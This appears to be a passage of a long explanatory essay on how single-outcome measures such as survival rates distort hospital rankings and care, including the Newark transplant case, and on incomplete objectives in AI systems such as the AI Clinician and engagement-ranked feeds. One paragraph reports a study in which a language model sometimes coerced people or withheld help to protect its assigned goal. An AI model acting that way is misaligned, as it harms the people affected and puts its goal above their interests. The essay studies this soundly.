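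For all five conditions, the hospitals with the most DNR patients had higher published death rates than the hospitals with the fewest, even after the researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses. The gaps ran from 0.4 to 1 percentage point. For heart failure, the rates were 11.7% and 10.7%. This difference is large enough to affect a hospital's standing, since the middle half of all hospitals fell between 10.5% and 12.7%.

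The same patients improve a hospital's score on a different measure. Medicare fines hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days, and hospitals with more DNR patients had lower readmission rates for all four conditions that count towards the fine. Of 2,948 hospitals, 200 avoided a fine in all three years of the study, and each extra percentage point of DNR patients was associated with 6% higher odds of doing so. Presumably, many patients who have limited their treatment choose not to go back to hospital, or die before they can. A hospital with many such patients can therefore score badly on survival and well on readmissions, and neither score necessarily reflects the quality of its care.

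Patients with DNR orders are often sicker in ways that billing records miss, so some of them would have died even if they had wanted resuscitation. The gaps therefore probably overstate the effect of honouring refusals, but the deaths lower the hospital's rating in either case.

Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, had more detailed data on how ill patients were. They compared deaths among 136,236 admissions with the predictions of APACHE IVa, a model that many American intensive care units use for rankings and that also leaves out limits on treatment. The main groups were:

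| Order in the first 24 hours | Admissions | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full therapy | 117,377 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| Limit on resuscitation | 11,929 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 1.17 |
| Comfort measures only | 878 | 39.6% | 74.1% | 1.87 |

The model predicts too many deaths overall. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.75 for all patients, so these ratios should be compared with 0.75 rather than 1. Relative to prediction, comfort-care patients died about two and a half times as often as the average patient. Anyone who ranks hospitals from such records, or trains an AI system on them, needs to know which deaths followed a decision to limit treatment.

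The problem matters more because units differ in their share of these patients. The share with some limit on treatment ranged from zero to 27.5% across the 162 units large enough to rank. The fifth of units with the highest rates recorded limits 3.6 times as often as the lowest fifth, and still 2.9 times as often after the researchers balanced 12 patient characteristics, including severity of illness. The remaining difference could come from patients' wishes, doctors' habits, record-keeping or illness that the data did not capture.

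When Nyambod and colleagues added treatment limits to the model, 38 of the 162 units moved to a different quartile of the ranking, and 13 gained or lost outlier status. Most units moved only a few places. Before the adjustment, the units that limited treatment most looked slightly worse than those that limited it least, with ratios of 1.01 and 0.98. Afterward, they looked clearly better, with ratios of 0.88 and 1.03.

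### Adjust, exclude or leave alone

The intensive care data come from a single remote-monitoring programme in 2014 and 2015. Nyambod and colleagues take no position on whether ratings should adjust for treatment limits, and there is a good argument against adjusting. In 62% of the comfort-care cases, the patient's record had an earlier entry for full therapy. If some of those patients were dying because of poor care, adjusting for the later order would excuse the unit for deaths it had caused. This objection applies less to orders from the first four hours, because the unit has had little time to do harm. Counting only those orders still moved 16 units to a different quartile.

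Hospitals could also exploit the way scores were adjusted for expected deaths. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day…*, note that the share of deaths British hospitals recorded under palliative care rose steeply between 2006 and 2013. They see this as a sign that hospitals were raising their expected deaths instead of reducing their actual ones.

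Even an accurate adjustment would remove only part of the incentive. In the invented example, suppose the model accounts for refusals and correctly predicts 7 deaths among the 10 patients who refuse ventilation, bringing the total expected deaths to 25. Alternatively, the calculation could exclude those patients, leaving 90 patients with 18 expected deaths.

| Scoring rule | Refusals honoured | Refusals overridden |
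|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 25/20 = 1.25 | 21/20 = 1.05 |
| Adjust for recorded refusals | 25/25 = 1.00 | 21/25 = 0.84 |
| Exclude patients who refuse | 18/18 = 1.00 | 18/18 = 1.00 |

Adjusting scores for patients who refuse treatment makes the comparison fair to a hospital that has many of them and honours their wishes. But the hospital can still improve its score by recording a refusal and then ignoring it. Only excluding these patients from the score removes that reward. However, nobody then checks how many of the excluded patients die, and staff could improve the score by moving patients who are likely to die into the excluded group.

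Excluding only patients with a comfort-care order from the first few hours would limit that risk, but it would also achieve less. In the intensive care data, it moved six units to a different quartile, while excluding all comfort-care patients moved 18. Nyambod and colleagues also suggest publishing each unit's rate of treatment limits beside its mortality ratio, so that readers could at least see when the two might be connected.

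### Keeping Darryl Young alive for a year

Unlike these studies, recordings from a heart transplant programme in Newark, New Jersey, show a hospital changing a patient's treatment to protect its score. From 2007, Medicare judged transplant programmes on the share of patients alive a year after surgery. A programme that fell too far below its expected rate could face an audit and lose its Medicare funding, and many private insurers pay only for transplants at Medicare-approved programmes. In the decade before 2019, more than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding and most of them closed, according to the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the recordings.

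Darryl Young, 61, received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. Six of the programme's 38 heart recipients from 2018 died within a year of surgery, so its one-year survival rate was 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. A seventh death would have lowered the rate to 81.6%.

At a staff meeting in April 2019, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, said the team needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next national report on survival rates. He also cautioned staff against offering the family palliative care before September, when Young would reach the one-year mark. A colleague asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment. Zucker replied that the team had refused them nothing and added, "We just haven't raised withdrawing it."

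Young had left no instructions about his care, which the hospital did not require of transplant candidates, but he had named his sister, Andrea, as his surrogate. Staff first asked her about his future care in late July, ten months after the operation, in a conversation that lasted about ten minutes and did not cover his prognosis in any detail. She later told ProPublica that she was considering a DNR order but was not ready to have the ventilator removed. The team kept the family from learning that there was a decision to make, but it did not override a refusal, and Andrea might have chosen to continue treatment even with full information.

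Zucker described the plan in May as a "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical solution". He argued that a programme saves nobody if regulators shut it down. The argument has some merit, since patients waiting for a heart have few alternatives and Young was very unlikely to recover. But the more immediate threat was a supervised improvement agreement, which Zucker expected to cost $2 million, rather than closure. Protecting the programme also didn't require secrecy, unless the team feared that an informed family would choose differently.

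The one-year mark affected other patients too. Three people familiar with the case of Yosry Awad, another heart recipient, said he was well enough to go home in May 2019. The team kept him in hospital over a holiday weekend, and the reason entered in his medical record was reaching his one-year anniversary. Awad had wanted to go home, but he said afterwards that he was grateful for his heart. A surgeon told colleagues about a lung recipient who had stayed until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died the same day.

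Young was still alive on his anniversary, and ProPublica published its investigation less than two weeks later. In December 2019, according to ProPublica, federal inspectors reported that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious finding. Much of their criticism concerned surgical safety. Three heart recipients had suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes, and the inspectors found no evidence that the hospital had followed its own recommendations on blood pressure monitoring. The survival rate had therefore been a useful warning of serious faults in the programme, and by keeping a patient alive to protect the rate, the team was hiding the evidence of those faults.

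The inspectors also confirmed much of what Andrea Young had said. In March and June, doctors had recorded a poor outlook for a patient whose details matched her brother's, but the inspectors found no sign that anyone had told his next of kin. In another case, the family of a heart recipient, Andrey Jurtschenko, had trouble getting a DNR order for him. When he returned to the hospital from rehabilitation, staff recorded that he had no advance directive. They did not consult his children, who were his surrogates and would have asked for a DNR order.

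The hospital disputed many of the findings but made the changes the inspectors required. It said staff had kept Young's family informed of his condition and options. Lawyers it hired concluded that concern about survival rates had not affected his care after the transplant, but that is hard to reconcile with the recordings. ProPublica reported that Zucker left in October 2020 after a year on leave.

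Young died on 12 September 2022, almost four years after the operation. In 2024 his sister sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. According to ProPublica, she alleges that severely low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage and that nobody asked her brother whether he had an advance directive. No ruling or settlement is publicly known.

In a separate settlement with the federal government in June 2025, the hospital agreed to pay $250,000 over allegations that its heart transplant doctors had failed to give patients and families important medical information in 2018 and 2019. The government said this failure led to unnecessary treatment. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2025), which announced the settlement, does not name Young. The hospital denied the allegations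 and said the settlement was not an admission of liability, according to *NJ pharmacies, Newark Beth Israel settle in health care fraud probe (updated)* (Redmond, 2025). The transplant programme is still running.

### Searching for delayed deaths

If many transplant teams did what Newark's did, deaths should dip just before the one-year mark and rise just after it. In 2020, researchers looked for this pattern among American heart, liver and lung recipients. Deaths did not significantly fall shortly before day 365 or rise in the two weeks after it in any of the three groups. Among lung recipients, however, the risk of death was about a third higher in the 30 days after the mark. The death rate was 0.76% in month 12 and 1.14% in month 13.

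Even if teams had postponed deaths on purpose, postponing only about 2 deaths per 1,000 recipients would be enough to explain that difference, because each postponement removes a death from month 12 and adds one to month 13.

An older study also found that the risk of death for lung transplant patients rose after the one-year mark. *Impact of the lung allocation score on survival beyond 1 year* (Maxwell, Levitt and colleagues, 2014) compared patients from three periods. Among those who had transplants between 2005 and 2010, the risk of death jumped by more than 40% in months 13 and 14. There was no such jump among patients from 1995 to 2000 or from 2001 to 2005.

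Around that time, a new system for allocating lungs (2005) led to transplants for older and sicker patients, and Medicare introduced its one-year standard (2007). Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the growing emphasis on one-year survival may be partly responsible. Sicker patients could explain more deaths in the long run, but they less easily explain a jump in deaths in month 13. Closer medical attention during the first year, followed by fewer check-ups, could produce the same pattern even if no one meant to protect a score.

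Such comparisons can detect a common habit of stopping treatment soon after the cut-off, but not a few isolated cases. In the 2020 study, 94 lung recipients died in month 12 and 113 in month 13, and about five postponed deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. The method would also have missed Young, who lived for three years past the cut-off, and Awad, whose life was not in danger. Death dates also don't show whether a family knew its options.

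Surgeons face a similar cut-off, because regulators and insurers often judge operations by deaths within 30 days. Qiu and colleagues studied 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's death rate on days 26 to 30 after surgery with its rate on days 31 to 35. No hospital had a statistically significant rise, and the researchers concluded that the results support the integrity of the 30-day measure.

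That conclusion is too strong. Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less because they were testing so many hospitals. Their article describes a test that ranks daily death rates, with five days on each side of the cut-off. There are 252 ways to divide ten days into two groups of five, so even if every day after the cut-off had a higher death rate than every day before it, the p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. If the researchers ran the test as they describe it, no hospital could have met their threshold.

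Their other evidence is a survival curve for all the hospitals together, which had no visible drop around day 30. An earlier study they cite found no rise in deaths after day 30 among heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York. Both results count against a widespread practice of delaying deaths. But their data covered only deaths in hospital, and most of the hospitals were large and urban. Newark was most likely unusual, though the lung transplant figures leave some doubt.

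### From one transplant score to four

A hospital can also protect its survival rate by avoiding patients who are likely to die. ProPublica reported in its Newark investigation that some transplant centres turned down very sick patients or rejected imperfect organs that might have been usable. Recent reforms address this problem more directly than the one in Young's case.

Medicare acted first. In September 2019, just before the Newark story appeared, it finalised a rule under which programmes no longer had to submit outcome data to receive Medicare payments. This greatly reduced the financial threat that had worried Zucker's team. But the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplant programmes, still reviewed them on the one-year survival of patients and of transplanted organs (grafts).

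In December 2021 the network's board voted to replace that test with four measures. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) explains that the old test covered only one phase of care, and that the network also wanted to increase the number of transplants. The network phased in the changes, adding organ offers in 2023 and waiting-list deaths in 2024. In March 2025 it relaxed the two graft measures for adults, raising the threshold from 1.75 times the expected failure rate to 2.25, according to SRTR, the registry that calculates the figures. The rules for adult transplants are now:

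| Measure | Threshold for review | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after joining the waiting list and before a transplant | More than 1.75 times the expected rate | 2 years |
| Acceptance of organ offers | Less than 0.30 times the expected rate | 1 year |
| Graft failure in the first 90 days | More than 2.25 times the expected rate | 2.5 years |
| Graft failure from day 90 to day 365 | More than 2.25 times the expected rate | 2.5 years |

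The network reviews a programme if there is more than a 50% chance that it has crossed any of these thresholds. It can require an improvement plan or a visit by outside specialists, and can ask a dangerous programme to stop operating. The thresholds for graft failure and for accepting organ offers are stricter for children's transplants, at 1.6 and 0.35 times the expected rates.

A centre now risks a review if it protects its survival figures by refusing too many organs, or if too many patients die on its waiting list. The new measures change less for someone in Young's position, because a death after a transplant still counts against the programme only if it happens within a year. None of the four measures covers whether patients received the care that they or their surrogates wanted.

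The higher threshold makes one more death less likely to trigger a review, which weakens the motive to postpone that death, but it may also let dangerous programmes escape attention. In 2018, Newark's six deaths among 38 patients amounted to about 1.9 times the national death rate, and a seventh would have made it 2.2 times, still below the threshold of 2.25. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the real measures adjust for patients' risks, pool two and a half years of results and treat the first 90 days separately. But a programme with those ratios on the graft measures would now fall into the network's "yellow zone", where the network encourages programmes to improve but does not require them to respond.

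## Why maximising one outcome sacrifices the others

When the American transplant network moved from one survival test to four measures, it lost an easy way to rank programmes. A programme may now accept more organs than its neighbour and also lose more grafts, and nobody can tell from the figures alone which is better. Jensen (2010), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, makes a general argument for a single measure, arguing that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once, so purposeful behaviour needs a "single-valued" objective. He was writing about companies and the accountability of their managers, and a manager with a dozen aims can always excuse a bad result on one by pointing to another.

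Survival has practical advantages as the sole measure. A death is easy to verify and counts the same in every hospital, whereas an auditor would struggle to check whether patients got the care they wanted. A poor survival rate is also hard to dismiss, and at Newark it pointed to real faults. Survival is also close to what many people want, and patients have to be alive to enjoy nearly anything else. About half of the Australians in Kenny and colleagues' experiment leaned towards longer survival or active treatment.

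In an emergency, when the patient is not known to have refused treatment, survival is usually the right objective, for the same reasons that justify resuscitation by default. Maximising survival also works well when the other outcomes improve with it. Better infection control prevents both deaths and disability, so a hospital that adopts it to improve its survival rate also helps the patients who care most about independence.

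Jensen's argument has a similar condition. He holds that maximising market value serves society when there are no monopolies or "externalities", which are costs that a firm imposes on others without paying for them. A survival score likewise serves patients if pursuing it doesn't harm them in ways the score leaves out. His logical point also requires only a single score, which can combine several outcomes, as the formula for Edith Marsh did.

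### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from an American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and both sides could be right.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and effort has a personal cost. The employer values all the tasks but can measure only some of them, usually with error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to the measured results. The worker then chooses whatever efforts give the best balance of pay and personal cost. (Economists call the employer the principal. For a hospital doctor that would be the hospital, although the doctor is supposed to act for the patient.)

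Suppose a doctor can spend his discretionary time each week on extra monitoring, which improves the survival figures, or on talking with patients about what they want, which improves no figure. He likes both, and the first hour of either is worth 6 points to him. Because he gets tired, each hour he spends on one task lowers the value of another hour of that task by 1 point and of the other task by half a point. He adds hours until one more would be worth nothing to him. Suppose also that patients need both, so that their benefit is the hours of monitoring multiplied by the hours of conversation. The hospital then offers a bonus for monitoring.

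| Bonus per hour of monitoring | Hours of monitoring | Hours of conversation | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes him work harder, and his total hours rise from 8 to 12. He likes the conversations as much as before, but the extra monitoring leaves him too tired for them. A small bonus helps patients, but a large one leaves them worse off than no bonus.

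Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a case like this, with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome to the worker, and C₁₂ describes how work on one task changes the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces, which is half an hour per hour in the example. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus further if the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). If the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the best bonus is zero or negative.

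The sign of C₁₂ matters most. It is positive in the example because both tasks draw on the doctor's energy. It would be negative if each task made the other easier, for instance if knowing a patient well reduced the effort of monitoring her. Suppose that an hour of one task adds half a point to the value of an hour of the other, and that the doctor's liking for the work is adjusted so that he again starts at four hours of each. A bonus of 3 for monitoring, the measured task, now raises monitoring to 8 hours and also raises conversation, the unmeasured task, to 6.

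Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in some conditions the best contract has no bonus. Their example is a building contractor who can switch time freely between finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. If the job is worthless to her without those qualities, a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for most doctors too.

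Another of their solutions is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A hospital could do this by having staff who are not judged on survival figures talk to patients about their goals.

The evidence for this is indirect. Fast-food companies, for example, typically paid managers of company-owned outlets no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running near-identical outlets kept at least 90% of sales. This fits the idea that employers avoid strong rewards when they also need workers to look after something hard to measure, such as the long-term value of the business. But it does not show how much unmeasured work a strong reward would have displaced.

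### Leaving something out of an AI system's objective

An AI system does not get tired, but the money, beds or screen space it allocates can still run out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts, which never cover everything an employer wants. It treats the gaps as fundamental rather than the result of poor engineering. People partly fill these gaps because they know what their community regards as wrong. A surgeon judged on survival still knows that it is wrong to operate on someone who has refused. Designers would have to build something equivalent into an AI system.

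In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what can happen when a system's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In their model, the person wants more of each attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each has a floor below which it cannot go. The system changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as it can get.

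Their first result is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

That may still be a good outcome for the person if the omitted attributes matter little. The second result gives two conditions under which continued optimisation eventually pushes the person's true utility below any given level, whatever method the system uses. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or too bad to accept. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes. The second is that the minimum value of at least one omitted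 attribute is low enough for the person to lose a lot.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a social media feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the objective. True utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began, and the same happens with any other pair. The best feed has 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the feed that maximises the sum of the first two has about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

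### When the result fails

A limit on how far the neglected outcome can fall can protect the person from an overall loss. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which someone values happiness and beauty equally, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. The best mix is about 3.3 of each. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who started with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly, from a total of 4 to 4.25, even though the system has sacrificed all the beauty.

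Neth also objects that the second result excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the objective eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing would have.

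This condition suits medicine better because a chance of living at home cannot fall below zero, which limits a patient's losses. If the most aggressive treatment available gave Marsh an 80% chance of being alive in a year but no chance of living at home, her score would be 0.80w, compared with 0.30 + 0.05w without treatment. The treatment would make her worse off if w is below 0.4. At w = 0.2 her score would fall from 0.31 to 0.16, while at w = 0.9 it would rise from 0.345 to 0.72.

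All of this assumes that the outcomes compete. If they don't, lowering an omitted attribute frees no resources, and the system gains nothing by doing it. Even when they do compete, harm doesn't always follow. In another of Neth's examples, gaining a unit of one attribute means losing a unit of the other, but the person always values a unit of the second twice as much as a unit of the first. An objective that includes only the second then leads to the best state for the person, however hard the system pursues it. The same is true for patients who always value survival above everything else.

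Outcomes can also compete much less than they first appear to. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that repeatedly suggests items to a user. Maximising engagement considerably reduces the user's utility, but a policy that takes utility into account comes close to the best possible result on both while giving up very little engagement. The model is deliberately simple, but it is a reason to check how much of the measured outcome a better balance would sacrifice before assuming the trade-off is large.

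The harm also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect objective causes catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a rough objective can improve on the status quo. The doctor's bonus and the social media feed show the same pattern of early gains followed by losses. An objective that worked well in a less capable system may therefore stop working when a more capable one pursues it.

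Adding the missing attributes to the objective does not always solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything a person values but weigh the attributes wrongly against each other. For example, a restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The system ends at a point where no attribute could rise without another falling, but of all such points, it can be the worst for the person. Cross and colleagues prove only that objectives this bad exist, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. How bad the result can be also depends on which trade-offs are possible. In Marsh's case, a system whose objective included her independence but put a weight of 0.9 on survival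 would still recommend surgery, even if her own weight on survival were 0.2.

### The remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is to make the system leave unchanged every attribute that the objective omits. If the objective otherwise matches the person's utility, any increase in the objective then also increases that utility. This is difficult because the system must avoid changing things that nobody has listed for it.

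The other remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. At each step, the objective should contain the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. As those attributes grow, further increases add less utility, and other attributes take their place. This guarantees improvement as long as the attributes in the objective are worth more, per unit of resources, than the ones left out. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and must not reduce omitted attributes for no gain. Without this last assumption, the safest course in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

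Combining the remedies reaches the best state, while each alone improves on the starting point but may fall short. At each step, the objective contains the most and least valuable attributes, and the system holds the rest constant while it moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

Neth thinks these requirements largely defeat the purpose. To choose the right attributes, a person would have to measure all of them and know how much each one matters, and people use incomplete objectives because they can't do that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse. That requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse, though harm may appear late or have some other cause.

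Updating and stopping both require a later step. A patient on dialysis can try it for a month, find that it is harder on her than she expected, and stop. Marsh's operation is a single decision, and if the patient ends up in a nursing home, improving the objective afterwards will not help her. When treatment is irreversible, doctors need to know what the patient values before it begins.

### Evidence from AI outside medicine

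Social media feeds offer a test of whether a measured outcome diverges from what people say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the algorithm's feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown.

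Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choice of political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So engagement was a reasonable guide to what users wanted overall but a poor one for political tweets. The study compared two feeds at one point in time, so we cannot tell from it whether stronger optimisation would have widened the gap.

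Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of roughly 20. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce what people already believe.

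This part of the study was exploratory, and the drawback may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. That version added a second aim to what users had asked for. Adding an aim is easier to justify for a feed that affects public debate than for a patient's decision about her own body.

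A language model given a goal may also have to choose between achieving it and avoiding harm to people. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 dilemmas in which it could keep its goal only by doing harm, such as coercing someone or withholding help. The model was more likely to do harm when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe. These two factors explained over half of the variation in its choices, so the model weighed the goal against the harm rather than pursuing the goal regardless of the harm. In the most realistic simulation, it took the harmful action in about 3% of runs, mainly because most runs ended without a clear decision either way. However, the severity ratings came from the model itself, and the researchers did not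 vary whether the people affected had objected. The study therefore leaves open whether a person's refusal would affect the model's choice beyond the harm it already recognised.

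## Treatment-learning systems rewarded only for survival

The AI Clinician, a well-known system for treating sepsis, had no way to receive the information that a patient had refused treatment, which a language model can read in her chart. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors commonly give intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues built the AI Clinician to find better doses from records of those doctors had already tried, and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

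### From hospital records to doses

The researchers trained the system on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. For each admission, they took up to 72 hours of data around the start of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps. They described the patient at each step with 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, called "states". A patient moves between states as her condition changes.

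The researchers also simplified treatment. They divided fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four for increasing amounts, and did the same for vasopressors. This gave 25 possible combinations at each step.

Next, they counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses. If 100 patients in one state received the same doses and 30 of them were in a particular other state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move was 30%. They left out moves seen fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

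The reward was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if she was not. Nothing else earned or lost points. The expected reward of giving doses *a* to a patient in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. T is the probability of moving to s′, R is the reward on arrival, which is zero until the patient's record ends, and V is the expected reward from then on. The 0.99 makes a reward count slightly less the later it comes. The system began with a random policy, calculated these values, switched to the best doses in each state, and repeated the process until no switch brought an improvement.

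The finished policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, measuring survival to the end of the hospital stay because they had no 90-day figures. Doctors there had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time.

### What +100 and −100 can express

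If we ignore the 0.99, a patient whose probability of survival is P has an expected reward of

100 × P − 100 × (1 − P) = 200 × P − 100

A 70% chance of survival scores 40 and an 80% chance scores 60. The doses with the highest chance of survival always score highest.

Different reward values would not change this. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes another sepsis system that used +15 and −15. Those values would rank the doses in the same order, and so would a penalty of −1,000 for death. With only two outcomes, a reward can rank one above the other but cannot express how much more it matters. A preference weight needs at least a third outcome, which for Edith Marsh is being alive but dependent on others, a state she values at w. The AI Clinician's reward was +100 whether a survivor went home or to a nursing home, and −100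 whether a patient died on a ventilator or in the hospice care she had chosen.

Adding a third outcome would not have been enough, because the system had no data on what patients wanted. The policy assigns doses to each patient state, so Marsh would get the same recommendation as a woman with similar readings who wanted every possible treatment.

Critics wanted the system to pursue short-term goals as well, such as adequate blood pressure. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had chosen 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients". They cited trials suggesting that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still worsen long-term survival. That is a good reason to prefer survival to a blood pressure reading, but it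 doesn't show whether survival matters more than independence or comfort. Many of Wong and colleagues' dialysis patients put comfort first.

A better defence is that the developers meant the system to advise doctors, who can find out whether a patient wants intensive treatment before asking which doses would give her the best chance of survival. If she does want it, the balance between fluid and vasopressors is largely a technical question, and survival is a sensible guide to the answer. The objective causes trouble if the doctor doesn't first find out what she wants, or if the doses that are best for survival damage something she values more.

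### Refusals in the training data

Nyambod and colleagues found that patients who limit their treatment can distort a hospital's ranking. Such patients can also distort what an AI system learns, including its advice for people who want full treatment. When a patient declines further treatment and dies, the system receives a reward of −100, and her death is counted as a result of the doses she received.

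Suppose 200 patients in the same state all want full treatment. Half receive a high dose of vasopressor and half a low dose, and the low dose works slightly better. The hospital's records also include 50 patients in that state who had refused ventilation. They all received the low dose, and only 10 survived.

| Records used | Survival, high dose | Survival, low dose | Score, high dose | Score, low dose |
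|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who wanted full treatment | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| All patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 150 | 20 | 7 |

Using all the records, the system would recommend the high dose to everyone in that state, although the low dose is better for the patients who want to live as long as possible. If the 50 patients had instead been on the high dose before they declined further treatment, their deaths would make the high dose look worse than it is.

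*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* reports that the system's developers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The developers identified these patients from their doses: a patient was excluded if she had received vasopressors at some point, was no longer receiving them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that time.

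This rule would identify many patients who died soon after their doctors stopped treatment, but it would miss a patient who had refused vasopressors from the start, since she never received any, and one who recovered enough to leave intensive care and then chose hospice. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% had died by day 90, so roughly 40% of the deaths that the reward penalised happened after the patient had left hospital. The number of these deaths that followed a decision to decline treatment is unknown.

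The rule did not use code status, which is also absent from the study's description of its patient data, so it could not distinguish a patient's refusal from a doctor's judgment that treatment was futile. The developers left these patients out of the training data, but nothing in the policy would stop it from recommending doses for similar patients later. A doctor who entered the readings of someone who had refused vasopressors could still get a recommendation to give the drugs.

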